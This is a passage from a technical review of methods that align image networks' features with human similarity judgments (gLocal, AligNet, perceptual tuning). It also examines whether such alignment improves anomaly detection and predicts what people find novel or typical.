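As a control, they fitted the transform to false answers, in which the odd one out was always an object the person had not chosen. This either changed nothing or made the features substantially worse. The improvement therefore seems to come from the information about the objects in people's answers.

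The local term preserves the network's own neighbours, whether or not people would agree with them. For example, a photograph of a beagle keeps the neighbours it had in CLIP, so if CLIP arranges dogs in a way that people find odd, the gLocal transform is not trained to correct it. A nearest-neighbour novelty score depends heavily on this local structure.

### AligNet

Besides the missing concepts, linear transforms are limited by the THINGS answers, which cover only 1,854 photographs. AligNet, from a team at Google DeepMind and several German institutes, avoids this limit by using a network as a stand-in for people. The study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. The method has four steps.

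1. **Tune a teacher.** The researchers fitted a linear transform to the features of SigLIP-So400m, a large caption-trained network. Its odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.24% to 61.7%.
2. **Cluster ImageNet.** They embedded ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs in the teacher's adjusted space and grouped them into clusters, which correspond to broad categories.
3. **Make triplets and label them.** Each triplet has two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher's similarities give the probability of each possible answer. The final set has ten million triplets, since a larger one brought no further improvement.
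4. **Train the students.** Seven other networks learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Here the training changed the networks' own weights and didn't just add a step at the end.

The labels are "soft", which means that they are probabilities instead of single answers. In the first step, the teacher learns from soft labels too. The THINGS triplets are almost all different, so there is usually only one person's answer to each, and one answer can't show whether the choice was obvious or nearly a coin toss. The researchers therefore used VICE, the model that infers mental dimensions from odd-one-out answers, to estimate how people would have split. Both steps measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target probabilities $p$ and the network's probabilities $q$:

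$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% and a network predicts 80%, 10% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.16, even though the network's top answer matches the most common human answer. Training to reduce the divergence corrects the network's overconfidence.

Training also penalizes the students for moving away from their original weights, which serves the same purpose as the identity matrix in the gLocal transform.

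After tuning, the students scored between 59.44% and 62.54% on the THINGS triplets, up from between 34.84% and 51.24%, and their scores were much closer together regardless of their original training. On the Levels dataset, they scored between 65.70% and 68.60% on coarse-grained triplets (the paper's main text gives 68.56% as the top score), compared with 61.92% for a typical person. On class-boundary triplets they scored between 93.09% and 94.24%, also above the typical person's score. On fine-grained triplets they scored between 58.93% and 62.92%, below the typical person's 65.92%.

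ImageNet photographs from the same basic category, such as dogs, moved closer together. Those from the same broad category moved somewhat closer, and those from different broad categories moved apart. Lizards that one classifier had placed near plants and fruits ended up near other animals.

### How a network can beat the human-to-human score

The network and the typical person are scored slightly differently. The network has to match the majority of all five people, while each person has to match the majority of the other four. A person's answer to the same triplet can also vary, while a network always gives the same one.

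Suppose that on every triplet 60% of people would choose image A, 30% image B and 10% image C. A network that always chooses A matches the majority of five random people about 75% of the time, if ties are broken at random. A random person matches the majority of four others only about 51% of the time, mainly because that person picks B or C 40% of the time.

A score above 61.92% therefore means that the network's choices are closer to the popular answer than a typical person's are. It doesn't mean that the network judges similarity better than people do, because success is defined as giving the popular answer. The network may also still have room to improve. The paper sometimes calls the human figure a noise ceiling, but in this example the best possible score would be 75% and the human figure would be 51%.

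### Uncertainty and response times

AligNet also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. A network's uncertainty was measured by the entropy of its three probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal. On coarse-grained triplets, the correlation between this entropy and people's response times was at most 0.184 before tuning. After tuning, it was 0.479 to 0.506 according to the main text, but close to 0.4 according to the supplement.

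For comparison, on coarse-grained triplets, disagreement among the five people who answered each one correlated with response time at only 0.325. Five answers give only a rough estimate of how split people are, and the network's probabilities vary more finely, so the network could well predict response time better.

This result may matter more for novelty than the accuracy scores do. Accuracy depends only on which similarity is largest, but uncertainty depends on how large the gaps between similarities are, and a novelty score also depends on the sizes of distances. However, the evidence covers only the three similarities within one triplet, and a novelty score has to compare distances across the whole space.

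### How much of the improvement comes from human judgments?

The teacher is a stronger network than most of the students, so copying it might help them even if it had never been fitted to human answers. The researchers checked this by training the same students on the untuned teacher. They also tried fitting a linear transform directly to each student, with a penalty like the global transform's. These are the coarse-grained Levels scores, in per cent:

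| Student | Original | Copying the untuned teacher | Linear transform only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (ImageNet labels) | 40.08 | 58.82 | 46.29 | 67.09 |
| ViT-B (ImageNet labels) | 36.10 | 56.15 | 40.96 | 67.72 |
| ViT-L (ImageNet labels) | 35.45 | 57.75 | 41.84 | 68.60 |
| CapPa | 42.99 | 53.55 | 66.73 | 66.06 |
| DINOv1 | 52.44 | 55.86 | 57.82 | 65.70 |
| DINOv2 | 57.38 | 49.37 | 66.09 | 68.56 |
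| SigLIP | 46.88 | 51.72 | 68.17 | 68.47 |

For the three classifiers, copying the untuned teacher accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. These networks had learned little about how broad categories relate to one another, and a caption-trained teacher supplied much of that information without any human similarity judgments. A linear transform improved them little, which supports the conjecture about missing concepts. For CapPa and SigLIP, which learned from captions, the linear transform alone did about as well as the full method. AligNet is therefore most useful for networks whose features lack the right information. For many others, a linear transform is enough and needs much less compute.

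Tuning the teacher on human answers before the students copied it improved accuracy less on fine-grained triplets (0.1 to 6.9 points) than on coarse-grained ones (8.3 to 19.2 points). The linear transform lowered fine-grained accuracy for five of the seven networks, with ViT-S falling from 51.30% to 43.41%. The THINGS answers contain little information about fine distinctions, so it is surprising that AligNet improved fine-grained accuracy at all. The researchers suggest that the gain comes from combining the broad structure of human judgments with the teacher's own local structure.

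The improvement was similarly uneven on ratings collected by Peterson and colleagues: AligNet improved the match for animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruits, furniture and vegetables. The AligNet researchers think this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles. If they are right, the match will be weakest for kinds of object that the human data cover poorly, which are likely to include novel objects.

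### Does a closer match make a network more useful?

When given one labelled example per class, AligNet's tuned students were more accurate than before tuning in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets, which included birds, flowers and scenes. DINOv2's accuracy on a dataset of pets rose to 2.7 times its original level. All the students also improved on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that networks tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

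They also improved on four tests of distribution shift, in which the test data differ from the training data. In these tests, a classifier learns a broad category from some of its members and then has to recognise others. The tests draw on ImageNet categories, and AligNet's triplets come from the whole ImageNet training set, so the features the classifier used had already been tuned on photographs of the same kinds of thing. This makes the results weaker evidence about inputs that are new to the whole system, not just to the classifier.

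Sucholutsky and Griffiths approached the question differently, by comparing networks that nobody had tuned. Their theory predicts that few-shot learning should be best at both high and low alignment and worst in the middle. It imagines two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a new object and tells Bob where it belongs by answering questions such as "is it closer to b than to c?" If Bob's sense of similarity differs from hers, some of her answers are wrong from his point of view. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of such answers. The number of answers Bob needs then grows in proportion to

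$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

This equals 1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0, about 1.9 at 0.1, and about 34 at 0.4. At 0.5 it is infinite, because Alice's answers are no better than coin tosses to Bob. At 0.9 it is back to 1.9, because if Bob knows that nine in ten of Alice's answers are the reverse of his own, he can reverse them all and be right nine times in ten.

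To test this, they measured the alignment of 491 image networks against more than 425,000 human ratings, then compared the five most aligned, the five least aligned and the five closest to the average. The next table shows these networks' accuracy on ImageNet-A and on two sets that show ImageNet categories in unusual forms, with alignment measured by ordinary (Pearson) correlation.

| Test | Most aligned (%) | Average (%) | Least aligned (%) |
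|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 59.93 | 10.26 | 30.89 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys, statues) | 61.57 | 39.16 | 51.33 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.06 | 26.90 | 38.11 |

The order was the same for few-shot learning. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary, and that making a poorly aligned network slightly more human-like could make it worse. They think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether alignment helps.

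The pattern in the data is clear enough, but it isn't obvious that the theory explains it. The theory predicts the worst performance when the two agents agree on half of the questions, as two unrelated systems would. Agreement well below half requires a systematic reversal of human judgment. Most networks' similarities correlate positively with people's, even if only weakly, so badly aligned networks should be close to one half, where performance should be worst. The statistical test also put the bottom of the U at the average alignment of the 491 networks, not at one half.

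A few unusual designs could have produced the left side of the U, since all the networks in the BEiT family had very low alignment and high few-shot accuracy. The correlations behind the table were also small, between 0.15 and 0.24, after correcting for each network's ImageNet accuracy. The relationship was weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs that people had rated.

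The naive transform raised alignment on four sets of human judgments but made few-shot learning much worse, so high alignment is not sufficient for good few-shot learning. Networks that match people well without being trained to may have learned something useful that also produces the match. If so, training another network to match people would not bring the same benefit. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that human representations do not help in fields such as protein folding and drug design, where a system should fit the physical laws instead.

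### Perceptual tuning helps some tasks and harms others

The answer also depends on which human judgments the network learns from. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned several networks on NIGHTS, the triplets of generated images used to train DreamSim. They used the same loss and light tuning as DreamSim, then tested the networks on tasks unrelated to judging similarity.

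Tuning networks on human similarity judgments improved counting most consistently. When networks estimated the number of objects in a picture from the most similar pictures in a collection, tuning reduced the error in 35 of 36 comparisons. People notice when two pictures have different numbers of objects, so tuning on their judgments probably led the networks to represent number. Tuning also helped networks find the same item of clothing in a shop's photographs. The share of queries for which the first result was a correct match rose from 4.59% to 8.62% for CLIP and from 13.54% to 23.39% for the combined network behind DreamSim. In most comparisons, networks also got better at marking out objects and estimating depth.

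On a group of seven standard datasets of natural images, DINO's classification accuracy fell on six, by 1.7 to 6.1 points, and rose on one. Sundaram and colleagues name flowers and pets among the datasets where accuracy often dropped. They suggest that flowers of different species can look very similar, so a network trained to put similar-looking pictures together loses some of its ability to tell them apart. The same loss could make a network miss a novel input that closely resembles a familiar one, such as a poisonous plant that looks like an edible one.

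Sundaram and colleagues also tried same-sized sets of triplets from other datasets. Triplets from BAPPS, the judgments used to train LPIPS, made little difference to counting and clothing retrieval, and triplets from THINGS made the results worse. This doesn't necessarily contradict gLocal and AligNet, which both improved networks with THINGS, because Sundaram and colleagues used only 13,900 triplets and a loss with no term to preserve the original structure. Counting and clothing retrieval also depend on details that THINGS answers mostly ignore. On clothing retrieval, the benefit of tuning on NIGHTS grew for about 1,000 training steps and then shrank, though the tuned network stayed ahead of the original.

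### Alignment from the start of training

The methods so far adjust a network that has already been trained. *Beginning with You* (2025) instead uses the NIGHTS judgments at the start of training, before the network learns to match images with captions, and reports improvements over the usual order. The improvements were largest on tests whose objects also appear in NIGHTS. Using the judgments earlier therefore does not remove the dependence on what the human data cover, a weakness AligNet also has with fruits and furniture.

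*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger networks, longer training, stronger alterations of the training images and stronger regularisation all tended to improve classification but reduce agreement with people about distorted images. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' findings on LPIPS-style distances. Developers who want both accurate classification and human-like judgments of distortion may therefore have to train explicitly for the latter.

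Researchers have recently begun to ask whether alignment also makes a network easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) treats alignment with human similarity judgments as a possible sign that people can interpret a network's individual features. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) measured interpretability by showing people what activates a feature and asking them to predict where it would respond in a new image. Features were consistently easier to predict in networks trained with labels than in networks trained without them. Networks trained on ImageNet labels had matched people worst on the coarse-grained Levels triplets, so a network can have individual features that people understand and still place broad categories at distances that seem strange to them.

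## Do human-aligned features improve anomaly detection?

Fitting a network's features to human similarity judgments can improve or worsen its anomaly detection, depending on the network and the kind of anomaly. Most of the evidence comes from *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, in which Muttenthaler and colleagues scored images by their distance from familiar ones before and after applying the gLocal transform.

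### One class against the rest

The usual test treats one class in a labelled image dataset, such as aeroplanes, as familiar and uses its training images as the reference set. Each test image's novelty score is its average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from the five nearest reference images. Images of other classes should score higher than new images of aeroplanes. Researchers repeat the test with each class as the familiar one and average the results.

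They evaluate the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies flagged against the share of normal images flagged by mistake, for every possible threshold on the novelty score. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image.

Suppose three aeroplanes score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two anomalies score 0.3 and 0.6. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an anomaly and an aeroplane, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A perfect ranking gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not show where to set the threshold.

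### The gLocal results

Muttenthaler and colleagues ran this test on ten datasets. These are the average AUROCs, in per cent, for three networks trained on captioned images:

| Network | Original | Naive transform | gLocal transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 89.65 | 90.75 | 91.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on 2 billion images | 94.79 | 93.09 | 96.65 |

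For the original CLIP ViT-L/14, the gLocal transform cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 9.8% to 4.8%. This was slightly better than the untransformed network of the same design trained on 2 billion images. Using between 2 and 20 neighbours instead of five made little difference.

The largest gain came on a version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose 100 classes form 20 broad groups of five. The reference set contained three classes from one group, and the normal test images came from the other two. For example, if the reference images show bears, leopards and lions, then tigers and wolves should count as normal, while a lorry should not. To do well, the network has to place tigers closer than lorries to the reference images. The AUROC of CLIP ViT-L/14 rose from 73.69% to 87.11%.

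The gLocal features improved on the original features in 35 of 40 comparisons (four caption-trained networks on ten datasets). Four of the five losses, all below half a point, came from a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million images from the public LAION collection. Its original features already scored about 98% or 99% on three of those four datasets, which left little room for improvement.

The naive transform raised the average for two of the networks in the table, even though it had badly damaged their few-shot learning. This makes sense if spotting an image from another class mostly requires knowledge of broad categories. For the network trained on 2 billion images, it lowered the average from 94.79% to 93.09%. That network already separated the classes well, so the loss of detail probably outweighed the better organisation. The global transform, which has no term to protect neighbourhoods,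 did about as well as gLocal (95.49% for CLIP ViT-L/14), so the extra term contributed little to anomaly detection.

The paper describes networks trained only on ImageNet labels as not improving, but the gLocal transform lowered their AUROC in 35 of 36 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, for example, ResNet-50 fell from 94.74% to 89.74%. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet features lack some of the concepts people use, which would explain the absence of a gain but not a loss. The transform may fit people's answers by exaggerating features, such as texture, that correlate with categories in the THINGS photographs but not elsewhere.

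A harder version of the test treats every class except one as familiar. This is closer to real use, where a system that has seen many kinds of things encounters a new one. The gLocal transform still raised CLIP ViT-L/14's score from 84.91% to 91.30% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.08% to 72.24% on CIFAR-100. But 72% is a poor score, because a new class usually closely resembles one of the 99 familiar ones.

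AligNet and tuning like DreamSim's improved results on other tasks, but those gains do not imply better novelty scores. For example, a network that places a sketch of a dog right next to photographs of dogs will classify the sketch correctly but give it a low novelty score, even if the user wants sketches flagged.

### When moving whole categories helps

Standard training does little to determine how categories are arranged in feature space. Classification loss does not reward placing a lizard nearer to a frog than to a fern, and in contrastive training, the exact positions of two groups barely affect the loss once they are far enough apart.

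In CLIP ViT-L/14, the THINGS photographs of a cat and a traffic light were 0.285 apart in cosine distance before the gLocal transform, slightly closer than curry and scrambled egg at 0.303. The transform increased the distance between the unrelated cat and traffic light to 0.982, but the distance between the two foods only to 0.401.

Aligning features with human judgments can help detect one kind of anomaly and hurt detection of another. Suppose a network has one feature for category and one for visual detail, and the alignment transform triples the category feature. The first two test images are compared with photographs of lions, and the other two with photographs of intact screws.

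| Test image | Gap in category | Gap in detail | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (normal) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lorry (anomaly) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Intact screw (normal) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Scratched screw (anomaly) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The transform corrects the order of the tiger and the lorry, but it also reverses the order of the screws, because it magnifies a small, meaningless variation in the category feature until it outweighs the scratch. The gLocal experiments did not test detection of flaws like the scratch. The closest test used a texture dataset, on which CLIP ViT-L/14 improved from 92.02% to 94.90%, but the anomalies there were other kinds of texture, not flaws in a familiar one.

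Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, call the two kinds semantic and sensory anomalies. They compared several detectors on both, using the MVTec collection for industrial defects. PatchCore, which compares small regions of images, scored 99.1% on MVTec but only 67.2% on CIFAR-10. A detector that tunes a network to tell normal images from generated imitations scored 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and 86.4% on MVTec. Neither detector used human similarity judgments, but the results suggest that features suited to one kind of anomaly are often poorly suited to the other.

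Some anomalies may have properties that the network does not encode at all, and reweighting its features cannot reveal those properties. Sivaprasad and Fritz try to catch these anomalies by adding a second score, which measures how much of the image the network's computation fails to account for. A linear transform fitted to human judgments does not include such a score.

### Why extra features can drown an anomaly

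Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue in *No Free Lunch* that having a network represent more features, to avoid missing relevant ones, eventually makes anomaly detection worse. They give the example of a person inspecting stones in a mine, where one stone is the largest, another the hardest and another the softest. The more properties the person considers, the less any single unusual property stands out.

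Their mathematical version gives each normal item $d$ independent attributes, all with mean 0 and variance 1. An anomaly is the same except that its first attribute is shifted by $\Delta$. The novelty score is the squared distance from the centre, which is the sum of the squared attributes. This sum averages $d$ for normal items, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, and $d + \Delta^2$ for anomalies. The gap between the two averages is $\Delta^2$ regardless of $d$, but the standard deviation grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so the detector's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

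With a shift of 3, which is large for a single attribute, the model gives an AUROC of about 85% for 10 attributes, 67% for 100 and 56% for 768, the length of CLIP ViT-L/14's embeddings. The drop is smaller with real features, since many of them vary together and an unusual object usually differs in more than one way, but it still occurs. In a set of medical records with eight measurements per patient, Reiss and colleagues treated healthy patients as normal and diabetic ones as anomalies. Detection improved as they added the four most relevant measurements and got worse with each of the other four.

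They then tested networks on images whose anomalies were not always new kinds of object. In one test, the familiar photographs all showed the same facial expression, and other expressions were anomalies. They compared nearest-neighbour scores with a simple classifier that used the same features but had seen examples of the anomalies. The classifier shows roughly how much of the relevant information the features contain. These are the AUROCs for DINO, in per cent:

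| What distinguishes the anomalies | Nearest neighbours | Classifier that has seen anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Model of car | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Height from which the car is viewed | 77.4 | 83.7 |
| Identity of a face | 100 | 100 |
| Facial expression | 60.0 | 89.2 |
| Style of beard | 60.6 | 94.2 |

DINO's features contain most of the information about beards and expressions, but the distances between those features barely reflect it. People would presumably notice a change from a smile to a scowl immediately. A transform fitted to the THINGS similarity judgments would be unlikely to help, because those judgments compare objects such as dogs and spaghetti.

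*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in four ImageNet classifiers. It used a different distance measure, Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how the features of familiar images vary together. Keeping only the directions that best separated familiar images from a particular set of anomalies raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of anomalies made detection worse for others, so choosing them requires knowing the anomalies in advance.

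Li and colleagues also give a case where reweighting would help very little. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and lorries and used dogs as the anomalies. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so it placed them in much the same region, and the AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance.

Reiss and colleagues conclude that a detector needs guidance about which attributes matter. Human similarity judgments can be seen as such guidance, since they give more weight to whatever people attend to when comparing things. Guidance can also make detection worse. In one experiment, where the anomaly was an unfamiliar person among photographs of familiar people, untuned features scored 97.5%, features tuned to recognise people scored 99.9%, and features tuned to recognise the angle of the head scored 72.8%. Human judgments about broad categories could similarly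 make a detector worse at finding anomalies unrelated to category. Reiss and colleagues add that important anomalies are often unexpected, so they are the ones that human guidance is least likely to cover.

### What class labels leave out

The one-against-the-rest test uses only class labels to define anomalies, not people's judgments of which images look strange. If the familiar class is dogs, a wolf and a lorry count equally as anomalies, and a detector gets no credit for ranking the lorry higher. A photograph of a dog riding a bicycle counts as normal, so flagging it lowers a detector's score.

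The test also favours human-aligned features, because the labels and the THINGS answers both mostly reflect human categories. A transform that pulls members of a category together and pushes categories apart should do well on a test of category membership. The gain is still useful if the user wants to catch new categories, but it is weaker evidence that the scores match what people find unfamiliar in general.

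Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, distinguishes rare images from interesting ones. An image can be statistically rare because of a small background variation that nobody cares about. Rarity can be defined mathematically as low probability under the data distribution, but there is no such definition of interest. As a challenge, Hoshen asks which image in ImageNet is the most anomalous. No labels exist to answer this, because nobody has specified what counts as normal.

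### Defining the unfamiliar by what people expect

Out-of-distribution detection means spotting inputs that come from a different source than the training data, and in practice researchers usually treat new classes as the inputs to spot. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that the purpose is safety, so a detector should instead reject any input on which the classifier's answer differs from what people expect, and keep the rest. It would reject a familiar dog that the classifier calls a cat, but keep a noisy photograph that the classifier labels correctly.

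The researchers use human-annotated labels to represent people's expectations. They set each detector's threshold to keep 95% or 99% of the training images that the classifier labels correctly, then measure the share of test images that the detector wrongly keeps or wrongly rejects. They test nine detectors on 45 classifiers and eight sets of images.

The simplest detector, which rejects an image when the classifier's top probability is low, often matched or beat newer ones. With the classifier VGG19 and the 99% threshold, it made errors on 31.8% of images on average. A detector based on nearest-neighbour distance made errors on 73.0%, mainly because it accepted almost every image from the four sets that contained only new categories. The ranking of detectors varied a lot between classifiers, so this does not show that distance always fails. But a novelty score that ranks images well can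 still perform badly once someone has to choose a threshold.

Zhu and colleagues' definition helps decide when to trust a classifier, but it doesn't measure how strange an image is. The same photograph can be in distribution for one network and out of distribution for another, and a bizarre photograph is in distribution if the classifier happens to label it correctly. The definition also needs a correct answer for each input, which many situations outside image classification do not have.

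Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, base their definition on people's performance instead of a network's. They point out that a person has no fixed training set, only a lifetime of varied experience, so "out of distribution" has no obvious meaning for people. Their substitute is how much a change to the images lowers human accuracy. They used an existing dataset in which people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, and scored each type and level of distortion by

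$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_d - \bar l_{u}}{s_{u}}$$

Here $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_u$ are the averages of people's accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, with each accuracy $p$ converted to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation of the converted accuracies for undistorted images. If typical accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the converted values fall from 2.94 to 1.39. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is about −3.1.

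The scores fell into four groups, from images about as easy as the originals to images that people could only guess at. Xu and colleagues argue that the last group is of little use for comparing networks with people, because people no longer agree with one another. In the middle groups, people's errors matched other people's better than any network's did. Networks trained on images and text came closest to people most consistently.

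This scale allows a fair comparison between distortions such as blur and low contrast, because it measures both by their effect on people. But only four people saw each level of distortion, and the score describes a set of images, not a single one. It also measures how hard images are to recognise, which is different from how strange they are. A badly blurred photograph of an ordinary dog is hard to recognise, but a sharp photograph of a bright purple dog is much stranger. Neither definition uses people's ratings of how novel an image looks.

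## Do distances between features predict what people find novel or strange?

People can agree completely about which things are alike and still find different things novel, because novelty also depends on what each person has seen. One simple measure of familiarity is an item's average similarity to everything in an observer's experience:

$$F(x) = \sum_i p_i\,s(x,i)$$

Here $s(x,i)$ is the similarity between item $x$ and things of kind $i$, and $p_i$ is the fraction of the observer's experience made up of those things. Suppose a cat has a similarity of 0.5 to a dog and 0.1 to a fish. Suppose also that 90% of the animals Ann has seen are dogs and 10% are fish, and that Ben's percentages are the reverse. Ann's familiarity with a cat is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, and Ben's is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14.

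Ann and Ben give the same answer to every question about similarity. For example, if dogs and fish also have a similarity of 0.1, both pick the fish as the odd one out among a cat, a dog and a fish. Yet a cat is more than three times as familiar to Ann as to Ben. So even a network with perfectly human-like distances would need a reference set that resembles people's experience to predict what they find novel.

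Predicting novelty from distances would also require the right rule for combining them. The usual novelty score uses only an item's nearest neighbours. If Ann and Ben each remember 100 animals, a cat's ten nearest neighbours are all dogs for both of them, because even Ben remembers ten dogs. Their scores differ only when the rule uses more than ten neighbours. With 20, the average similarity is 0.5 for Ann and 0.3 for Ben.

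People's memories probably work more like an average over everything stored than a search for the best match. Simpson, Wixted and Brady explain in *Memorability as An Emergent Property* that most formal models of recognition memory add up an item's similarity to all stored memories. On this view, someone who has seen many mugs will find any new mug familiar.

### Counting similar things

The simplest way to measure novelty is to count how often an observer has met an item. Becker, Modirshanechi and Gerstner (2026), in *Representational similarity modulates neural and behavioral signatures of novelty*, describe the standard version, which (without forgetting) is

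$$N(s) = -\ln\frac{C(s)+\varepsilon}{t+n\varepsilon}$$

Here $C(s)$ is the number of times item $s$ has appeared, $t$ is the total number of observations and $n$ is the number of different items. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets the weight of the model's starting assumption that all items are equally common. With four items and $\varepsilon = 1$, each item's novelty starts at 1.39. After one item appears, its novelty falls to 0.92 and the novelty of the other three rises to 1.61.

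Counting doesn't match how people would see items that are similar but not identical. Becker and colleagues give the example of two paintings by the same artist. The second painting is either as novel as one in a completely different style, if it counts as a new item, or as familiar as the first painting shown again, if it counts as the same item.

Programmers met the same problem when they began rewarding game-playing programs for finding new situations. Almost every screen in a video game differs a little from the last, so the count of earlier appearances is nearly always zero. *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain* (Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust, 2019) describes several solutions. Some programs group similar screens before counting them, and another compares each screen with familiar ones held in memory, much as a nearest-neighbour novelty score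 does.

The model from Becker and colleagues replaces the separate counters with overlapping ones:

$$p(s) = \sum_j w_j\,k_j(s)$$

Each $k_j$ covers a range of similar items, and its weight $w_j$ grows when an item in that range appears. Novelty is still $-\ln p(s)$. Familiarity has the same form here as it did for Ann and Ben, but with overlapping ranges instead of kinds of animal.

Their illustration uses striped patterns at different angles. Suppose there are four ranges, centred at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, and each falls steadily to zero at the centre of the next. An observer sees a pattern at 45° and then a second pattern. The table shows the second pattern's novelty with $\varepsilon = 1$ and each range scaled to a height of 1. The two counting models each have four counters. One treats patterns as different items if their angles differ by more than 10°, and the other if they differ by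 more than 20°.

| Angle of second pattern | Counting, 10° threshold | Counting, 20° threshold | Overlapping ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° (identical) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 1.61 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| 85° | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.50 |

In the counting models, the pattern at 60° is either entirely new or entirely familiar, depending on the threshold. When the ranges overlap, novelty rises gradually with the difference in angle.

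The full model also reduces the weight of old observations by a fixed fraction at each step. If the fraction is 10%, an observation keeps about 35% of its original weight after ten steps. Ann and Ben could therefore find different things novel if they had seen the same animals in different orders.

Becker and colleagues tested the model on two public datasets from mice. In an experiment by Homann and colleagues, mice watched a short sequence of images up to 38 times before a new image replaced the last one in the sequence. Each image combined 40 striped patches with random properties, so a new image could share features with the familiar ones. The model's ranges imitated those of cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to stripes of a particular angle, size and position. Becker and colleagues report that the model explains how similarity between images affects these cells' response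 to a new one. In the other dataset, mice explored an unfamiliar environment, and the model explained how familiarity with one place carried over to nearby places.

In such experiments, researchers know which test images each animal has seen, something they never know about an adult's experience of cats and dogs. But mice can't say what they find strange, and similarity between stripes is much simpler than similarity between everyday objects. Applying the model to photographs would require ranges that reflect how people generalise from one object to another. Human similarity judgments could help set these ranges, but the weights would still have to come from experience.

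Research on primate brains also suggests that similarity and novelty are separate quantities. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex respond less strongly to an image after the animal has seen it, and part of this reduction carries over to similar images. Jaegle and colleagues treat the neurons' responses as a vector whose direction shows what the image is and whose length shows how novel it is. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it would miss the change in novelty.

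### How typical is it?

Researchers have more often asked people how typical an item is of its category than how novel it looks. Typicality is easier to compare with a network because the question specifies the reference set. Someone rating how typical a pictured teapot is compares it with other teapots, and researchers can give the network pictures of teapots too.

Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, showed 30 people 128 photographs from eight ImageNet categories, such as bananas, pillows and teapots. People rated how well each photograph fitted their idea of its category, from 1 (very well) to 7 (very poorly). The researchers then tested whether three image classifiers ranked the 16 photographs in each category in a similar order, mainly using how strongly each network assigned a photograph to its category.

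The average rank correlation with people's typicality ratings was 0.67 for AlexNet and OverFeat and 0.63 for GoogLeNet. Older hand-designed features reached only 0.28. Ratings from random halves of the participants correlated at 0.92, roughly the noise ceiling. GoogLeNet was the most accurate classifier of the three networks but did not predict typicality better. This fits the later finding that better classifiers don't reliably match human similarity judgments.

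They also tested a measure very close to a novelty score. For each category, they averaged the network's features over 1,300 training photographs and measured the cosine distance of each new photograph from this average. With features from the top layer, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was again 0.67 for OverFeat and AlexNet. Features from earlier layers did worse. Distance in a late layer can therefore predict fairly well which photographs people consider good examples of a category, such as bananas, even though the networks were not trained on typicality.

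In one failure, people rated rectangular bed pillows as more typical than decorative sofa cushions, while OverFeat did the reverse. Lake and colleagues suggest this is because the ImageNet training set has surprisingly few bed pillows. If so, OverFeat is like Ben, because its training data contain the wrong proportions of the two.

People seemed to compare bananas with an ideal, a yellow banana without spots, but OverFeat rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly as that ideal. Most real bananas are imperfect, so the average banana isn't the ideal one. Even human-aligned distances would therefore mispredict people's judgments if they were measured from the average banana.

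The correlations also varied a lot between categories. AlexNet's was 0.84 for coffee mugs but only 0.21 for teapots. The researchers chose categories with a wide range of typicality and photographs that covered as much of that range as possible, so the average correlations are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen photographs.

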